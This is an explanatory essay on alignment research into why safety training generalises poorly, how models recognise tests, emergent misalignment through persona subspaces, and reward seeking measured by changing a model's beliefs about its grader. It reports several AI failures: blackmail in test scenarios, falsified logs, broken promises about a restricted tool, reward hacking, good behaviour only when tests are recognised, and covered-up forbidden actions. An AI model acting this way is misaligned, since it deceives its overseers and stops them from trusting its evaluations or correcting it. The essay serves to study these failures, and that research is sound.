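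*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less favorable. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people's computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* for every model since Claude Opus 4.5, so these methods evidently haven't prevented all serious misconduct.

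The successful experiments are compatible with Lindsey's assessment that training usually generalizes poorly, because they show what is possible after a long search for good training data. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported the techniques that worked surprisingly well. Their unsuccessful attempts, such as the 10,000 correct responses that reduced misconduct only to 15%, are examples of the poor generalization Lindsey describes.

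The search makes the best results look somewhat better than they are. Suppose a team tries 20 datasets that all reduce misconduct to exactly 10%, and each measurement has a typical random error of 3 points. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be around 4%, and the team would overstate its success if it reported only that one. An error of this size is far too small to explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could easily affect the ranking of two good methods.

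AI systems can now carry out this kind of search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used in their search, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These results are encouraging, but only for problems that developers can already measure.

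### Did the models recognize the test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being tested. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognizes, the measured rate of misconduct is

measured rate = (1 − r) × m

where r is the share of tests it recognizes and m is how often it misbehaves in the others. If Claude Sonnet 4 recognized none of the tests at first, then m was 22%. Training could have reduced the measured rate to 1% by lowering m to 1%. It could also have left m at 22% and taught the model to recognize about 95% of the tests. The score alone doesn't distinguish these possibilities, which have very different consequences for real use.

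This has happened to some extent in practice. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda recalled that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed perfectly aligned, with 0% misconduct in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that the model had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic had trained the same model on scenarios like the agentic misalignment tests. Such training may teach a model what tests look like as well as how to behave, though nobody has shown that it did so here.

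Even without any safety training, models can also learn to recognize tests. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a stage of o3's training meant only to improve its abilities. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. They point out that such a model could get through later alignment training by working out what the graders want, without adopting the intended values.

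A model's written reasoning also doesn't record everything the model has recognized. In one test, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of capability training and release, the rate of falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and that of reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

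The studies of safety training address this problem to different degrees. The models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the agentic misalignment scenarios, so they can't have memorized them, but they could still have recognized a situation as contrived. In the chat tests of OpenAI's experiment with stories, the models trained on stories about good AIs and about bad AIs both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. The researchers suggest that the stories may have made AI safety more prominent in the models' processing, and they list test recognition among the effects that future work should control for.

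Jagadeesh and colleagues provide the best check on whether the gains depend on the model recognizing a test. Sixteen of their 53 benchmarks use prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, which shouldn't look like tests. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 benchmarks, as calculated from the published averages. Test recognition could explain some of this difference, but so could the benchmarks' subjects or the smaller room for improvement in ordinary conversations. At least part of the improvement seems to extend to real use.

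A model can also behave worse when it recognizes that a situation is artificial. If Kutasov and colleagues are right that the model continued the blackmail scenario as a dramatic story, the original 22% may overstate how often it would have misbehaved in a real company.

### A general rule or wide coverage?

Even if none of the models recognized the tests, broad improvement wouldn't show that they had learned a general rule. Suppose the advice conversations taught three heuristics: leave people's secrets alone, tell the responsible person when someone wants to avoid oversight, and accept decisions by people with the authority to make them. The blackmail scenario would activate all three, and the model would behave well without any general rule against harming people.

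To tell the two apart, testers would need a case where someone would be harmed but none of the three heuristics applies. For example, an assistant that plans deliveries might meet its targets by serving the most remote clinic last every day, which involves no secrets, evasion of oversight or disobedience. A model with a general rule would notice the harm to the clinic's patients, while a model with only the heuristics would probably keep the schedule. To design such a test, testers have to guess which heuristics the model has, and a real model may have thousands.

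The health experiment is harder to explain by narrow heuristics, since no rule about medicine applies to impossible coding tasks. But a heuristic such as "admit it when you can't do what the user asked" would apply to both. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their traits and benchmarks may share such features, and regard this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies may account for much of what alignment tests measure.

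Their own data give this idea limited support. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on many alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107 between any two tests. This was more than chance would produce, and a single factor accounted for 28% of the variation. But knowing which of two models did better on one test usually doesn't help much in predicting which will do better on another. If one general rule determined most of the results, we would expect stronger correlations, unless the tests are very noisy or the models hardly differ in how well they follow the rule.

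When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the average health score fell by 0.25 for the comparison model and by 0.12 for the model trained on the traits. The training evidently made good behavior harder to override, but stronger heuristics would have the same effect, so this doesn't settle the question either.

### The missing internal evidence

Researchers have shown that Llama uses some of the same neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, and that a result copied from one task works in the other. Nobody has published a comparable result for any of these safety training methods. Kutasov and colleagues say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation for several of their findings. Li and colleagues analyzed the reasons their models wrote down, but these are part of the models' behavior and don't directly show their internal computation. Jagadeesh and colleagues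 leave how models represent the beneficial traits to future work.

The existing internal evidence is mostly about what can go wrong. Examples include Anthropic's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad bad behavior.

Researchers could adapt the addition experiment by looking for directions in a model's internal state that represent its judgment that an option is wrong, using only conversations in which it advises a user. They would then copy this part of the state into a run where the model itself can blackmail someone. If copying this judgment prevented the blackmail, and copying the judgment that an option is acceptable made blackmail more likely, the model would be using the same representation for advice and for action.

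Doing this before and after the advice training would also show what the training changed. The model may already have judged blackmail wrong without this affecting its actions. If so, the training connected that judgment to the model's decisions, which could explain why so little data was enough. If the training instead created many separate responses, copying the judgment should work in some scenarios and fail in others.

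### How much a good score is worth to a forecaster

If these experiments were the only evidence, a forecaster would need to know how a model achieved a good score before using that score to predict the model's values. Suppose a model with a general rule passes a test 90% of the time. A model with only narrow habits might also pass 90% of the time if it was trained on cases like the test, so a pass wouldn't help tell the two apart. If it was trained only on advice conversations, it might pass 20% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds in favor of the general rule by 90/20, or 4.5.

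This advantage doesn't last if developers keep using the same test to choose their training data. They will keep methods that happen to produce good habits for that test, and a narrow model will pass more and more often. If it eventually passes 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Forecasters therefore need some tests that developers haven't used for training or for choosing between methods.

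## Unwanted dispositions that spread: emergent misalignment and reward seeking

Rewarding good behavior in health conversations made an OpenAI model less likely to cheat on coding tasks. Bad behavior can also spread beyond the tasks used in training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

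In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. Models trained on this version mostly did not show the broad misalignment.

If the model were only a collection of task-specific heuristics, we wouldn't expect either result. If fine-tuning had only taught it rules such as "don't check what the user types into this form", those rules wouldn't apply when someone says they are bored and wants a suggestion. The two versions of the data also teach nearly the same rules about code, yet only one had much effect outside coding. The training must have changed something the model uses both in coding and in other conversations. This could still be a heuristic, if the model uses it almost everywhere.

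### Evidence about the author

Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In one, the inference account, a model learns from the examples what kind of author it is supposed to imitate. Suppose the probability that the author is bad starts at 1%, and that bad authors write insecure code without being asked 50% of the time, compared with 5% for careful authors. Each insecure example multiplies the odds that the author is bad by ten, so two examples raise the probability from 1% to about 50%. But if a teacher has asked for insecure code, careful authors are as likely to provide it as bad ones, so the examples don't change the probability.

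On the accumulation account, training changes whichever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also happen to affect other behavior. The two accounts differ on whether the link between the narrow task and broad misbehavior exists before fine-tuning.

To look for such a link, Nadaf examined Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful, so the difference in its internal state came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf extracted the four directions that best captured this difference, which together form a persona subspace.

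The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The subspace for code overlapped with the others about as much as they overlapped with each other. Writing style explains only a small part of this overlap, since the shared persona subspace overlapped with a similar subspace for style by 0.18.

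### Removing and adding the persona

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to give reckless advice on one subject, while removing the persona subspace from its internal state throughout training:

new state = old state − R(Rᵀ × old state)

Here R contains the directions of the subspace. In other experiments, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model or blocked weight changes that would write into it.

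| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4%, rising with the dose | No misalignment with a random direction |
| Block weight changes along the subspace | 26.6% | 26.7% with no blocking |

The second result is the strongest evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment, because this model had no harmful fine-tuning. The effect grew with the dose, from 0.3% at the lowest to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. The persona seems to make bad answers somewhat more likely in many situations, without determining any one answer by itself.

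The first result doesn't show that one can keep the narrow behavior while preventing it from spreading to other subjects, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give reckless advice on the training subject. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third.

Blocking the weight changes may have failed because the original weights could already write into the subspace, so training only had to activate them more often. This comparison also used a different fine-tuning setup, in which fewer weights could change.

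The persona existed before fine-tuning, which fits the inference account, but Nadaf's evidence about the author's intent is weaker. For 69% of the question groups, the first weight change from insecure code moved the model further toward bad answers than the first change from the educational version did. But the difference was only about 7% of the total effect, and a first change based on harmless chat pointed even more strongly toward bad answers. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. This smaller model therefore did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found.

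All these measurements come from one model. Nadaf also reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reduced broad misalignment by removing a persona subspace from models of two other sizes. When they instead pushed a model's state away from the persona during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the push. Finding the relevant directions therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of every intervention on them.

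### An uneven spread

Even a broadly misaligned model behaves much worse on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that average harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 across questions. They asked whether they could predict these differences from the model's internal state before the harmful fine-tuning.

They ran the original model on each question, without letting it answer, and measured how strongly its internal state pointed along 150 random directions. A simple regression on these measurements explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. They fitted the regression to some of the fine-tuned model's scores and tested it on others, so a developer would still need to fine-tune the model and test it on some questions before predicting its scores on the rest.

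Scores also had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, before it was trained to be an assistant. Some bad answers may therefore be old tendencies that earlier safety training had suppressed. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this possibility. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the upvoted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers are little evidence of a malicious author, so fine-tuning may also damage earlier safety training in a way that doesn't depend on a bad persona.

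### Why the broad lesson may be easier

A model could fit the insecure code through a narrow solution, by becoming bad only at security. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) measured efficiency and stability and found that the broad solution is much easier to reach. A solution is efficient if it fits the training data with a small change to the weights, and stable if it still fits the data after a small disturbance to the weights.

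This makes sense if the model already represents a reckless persona. To give bad advice only about money, it would have to strengthen that persona and also learn to suppress it on other topics. The broad solution needs only the first change. Similarly, training favored the general procedure in modular addition because it needed smaller weights, but in that case the general solution was also the one the researchers wanted.

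Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the size of the weight changes over the course of fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No run learned this advice equally well while staying clearly better aligned elsewhere. They tried only a few ordinary kinds of schedules for these changes, so the result doesn't rule out a narrow solution.

Variety in the bad data may strengthen the effect. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects and measured how much more probable bad answers to unrelated questions became. The increase was larger than the separate effects of the four subjects would explain. But the extra effect was only about a tenth of the total, and it didn't appear reliably in the answers the models actually gave.

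### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A broad disposition can also develop without bad examples. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often automated, scores what the model does. The model may then learn reward seeking, which means choosing actions because it predicts they will score well with whatever grades it. The approval-seeking laboratory assistant was an invented example of this.

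Neither high scores nor cheating shows that a model is reward seeking. A model that skips every difficult software test may only have learned a narrow heuristic, without representing a grader. Sometimes a model's written reasoning gives clearer evidence. One version of OpenAI's o3 received a request for a random odd number alongside stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. But models can act on beliefs about graders without writing them down.

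Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed what models believe about the grader and measured whether their behavior changed too. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is

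rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't − rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

The users' and the grader's preferences must conflict because a model that only wanted to please users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader likes. The documents described only preferences, not how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behavior to copy.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run meant only to improve its abilities. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on average. When the documents contrasted users with OpenAI's leadership and involved no grader, the gap changed comparatively little.

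A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
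| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who tested the late version only under the second belief would have found it quite honest.

### Can the measurement be trusted?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. Its grader gap for list styles was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which fit Redwood's impression that training had instilled the cheating less deeply in that model.

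The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes several limits. The trend in o3 was stronger on some tasks than on others, and the researchers treat reward seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs. Models may also recognize the conflict as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. Its choice would have counted as evidence against reward seeking, even though its reasoning was a clear case of reward seeking.

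The o3 versions also hadn't received safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. There is some evidence from newer models, though. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader isn't the same as seeking its approval, but in Claude Fable 5, weakening the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward.

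The trend doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji applied the method to Olmo 3 and didn't replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its training may have differed from o3's in amount or variety, or it may have learned less about graders before reinforcement learning.

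### Which traits spread

Whether reward seeking spreads should depend on how common it is at first and how much it helps. The team behind the Beam language model borrowed an equation from population genetics to describe this. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they consider a common training method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. If a behavior appears in a share π of the attempts, one round of training strengthens it by

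k × π × average advantage

where k is a constant and the advantage measures how far those attempts score above the group's average. If attempts with the behavior score g higher than attempts without it, their average advantage is (1 − π)g, so the gain is k × g × π(1 − π). With the same g, a behavior that appears in half of all attempts gains strength about 25 times as fast as one that appears in 1%. A behavior that never appears can't spread, however useful it would be.

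The team predicted changes more accurately when they used both a behavior's starting frequency and its advantage. They compared predicted and actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also explores how a small head start can grow during training.

A trait can spread even if it doesn't cause the high scores, as long as it tends to accompany them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology:

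change in a trait's average level = selection + transmission

Selection is positive if answers with more of the trait earn more reward. Transmission is the change in the trait within the same answer, for example when new weights make that answer activate an internal feature more strongly. The researchers tracked internal features of a model as it learned to solve math problems, and the equation accurately accounted for the changes. A feature's initial correlation with reward predicted whether the feature would rise or fall, but not by how much. Because this correlation can change during training, the equation may describe each step well but still forecast the whole run poorly.

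### Two strategies in many environments

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures. They want measurements to give researchers a shared way to test arguments about why traits spread, most of which are still qualitative. One hypothesis that needs such tests is that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge, as it does in *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical toy model.

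A simpler example, with a fixed amount of practice, shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains for a total of 120 rounds, divided equally between several environments, such as different kinds of coding and research tasks. It can learn a separate local trick for each environment, or a single general strategy of working out what the grader checks. A local trick starts with a 30% success rate and gains half a percentage point per round in its own environment. The general strategy starts at 20% and gains only a quarter of a point per round, but practice in one environment also helps in the others. In the table, "full transfer" means that practice helps just as much in the other environments, and "half transfer" means that it helps half as much.

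| Environments | Rounds in each | Local trick | General strategy, full transfer | General strategy, half transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 30 | 45% | 50% | 39% |
| 12 | 10 | 35% | 50% | 36% |

The general strategy starts out worse than the local tricks and improves more slowly, but with full transfer it wins once there are more than three environments. With half transfer it needs more than nine, and with no transfer it never wins. Adding environments helps the general strategy here only by leaving less practice for each local trick.

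The example assumes that the model practices both strategies equally, but in *Physics of RL* a strategy improves faster the more often the model uses it. Reward seeking could still win even if the model rarely used it at first, provided that it started with an advantage in skill and training was varied enough. The rarer it was at first, the more environments this took.

*Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader. In practice, knowing that a grader will run certain software tests doesn't much help a model that can't write working code. A commenter pointed out that if reward seeking depends this heavily on task-specific skills, training might just keep improving those skills.

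A more basic objection is that reward seeking isn't the only general strategy. Arithmetic and working out what the user wants also help in many environments. The table would look the same if the general strategy were to serve the user, so the argument explains why varied training favors a general strategy but not why that strategy should be reward seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes reward seeking as one of several motivations that training could favor equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

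### Cheating that spreads only partly

A habit of cheating learned in training can spread only partly to new situations. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on many coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The researchers chose the tasks to encourage a broad habit instead of a few memorized tricks. The models also cheated in new situations, such as a chess test against a strong program, but they sometimes missed shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers or didn't try very hard to find any. A model that consistently pursued reward should have taken more of these opportunities, unless it couldn't notice them.

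Researchers also built these models to misbehave. Biologists can compare a laboratory animal with the species they want to understand, but *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that alignment researchers don't yet know what dangerous future models will look like. The o3 experiment avoids part of this problem because its training wasn't designed to produce reward seeking. But it followed a single training run and didn't vary the number of environments, so it can't show that variety caused the trend. To test that prediction, developers would have to train copies of a large model using the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments, and compare their grader gaps.

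### A general disposition nobody intended

Suppose a developer trains an AI laboratory assistant on 1,000 kinds of task so that it won't depend on narrow habits. Two general strategies work well: doing what the scientist wants and doing what the grader rewards. If the graders for 20 kinds of task reward the wrong thing, the first strategy is rewarded on 980 kinds and the second on all 1,000. The variety that discourages narrow habits then gives reward seeking a small but steady advantage.

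More variety of the same kind wouldn't remove this advantage. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a few levels helped because an agent that only ran to the right then missed some rewards. But a reward seeker that correctly predicts what the grader wants won't be penalized on any task. The developer would have to correct the 20 graders, and even then the two strategies would only earn the same reward. Which one the model learned would depend on its starting point, including any personas it already represented, and training such as that in *Teaching Claude Why* might influence this.

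Consistently good behavior across all 1,000 kinds of task would therefore be weak evidence about what the assistant will do when nobody is grading it. A reward seeker might still behave well by doing what it predicts a good grader would approve of, or it might stop caring about the result. Testers would learn more by changing what the assistant believes about its grader and checking whether it still does what the scientist wants.
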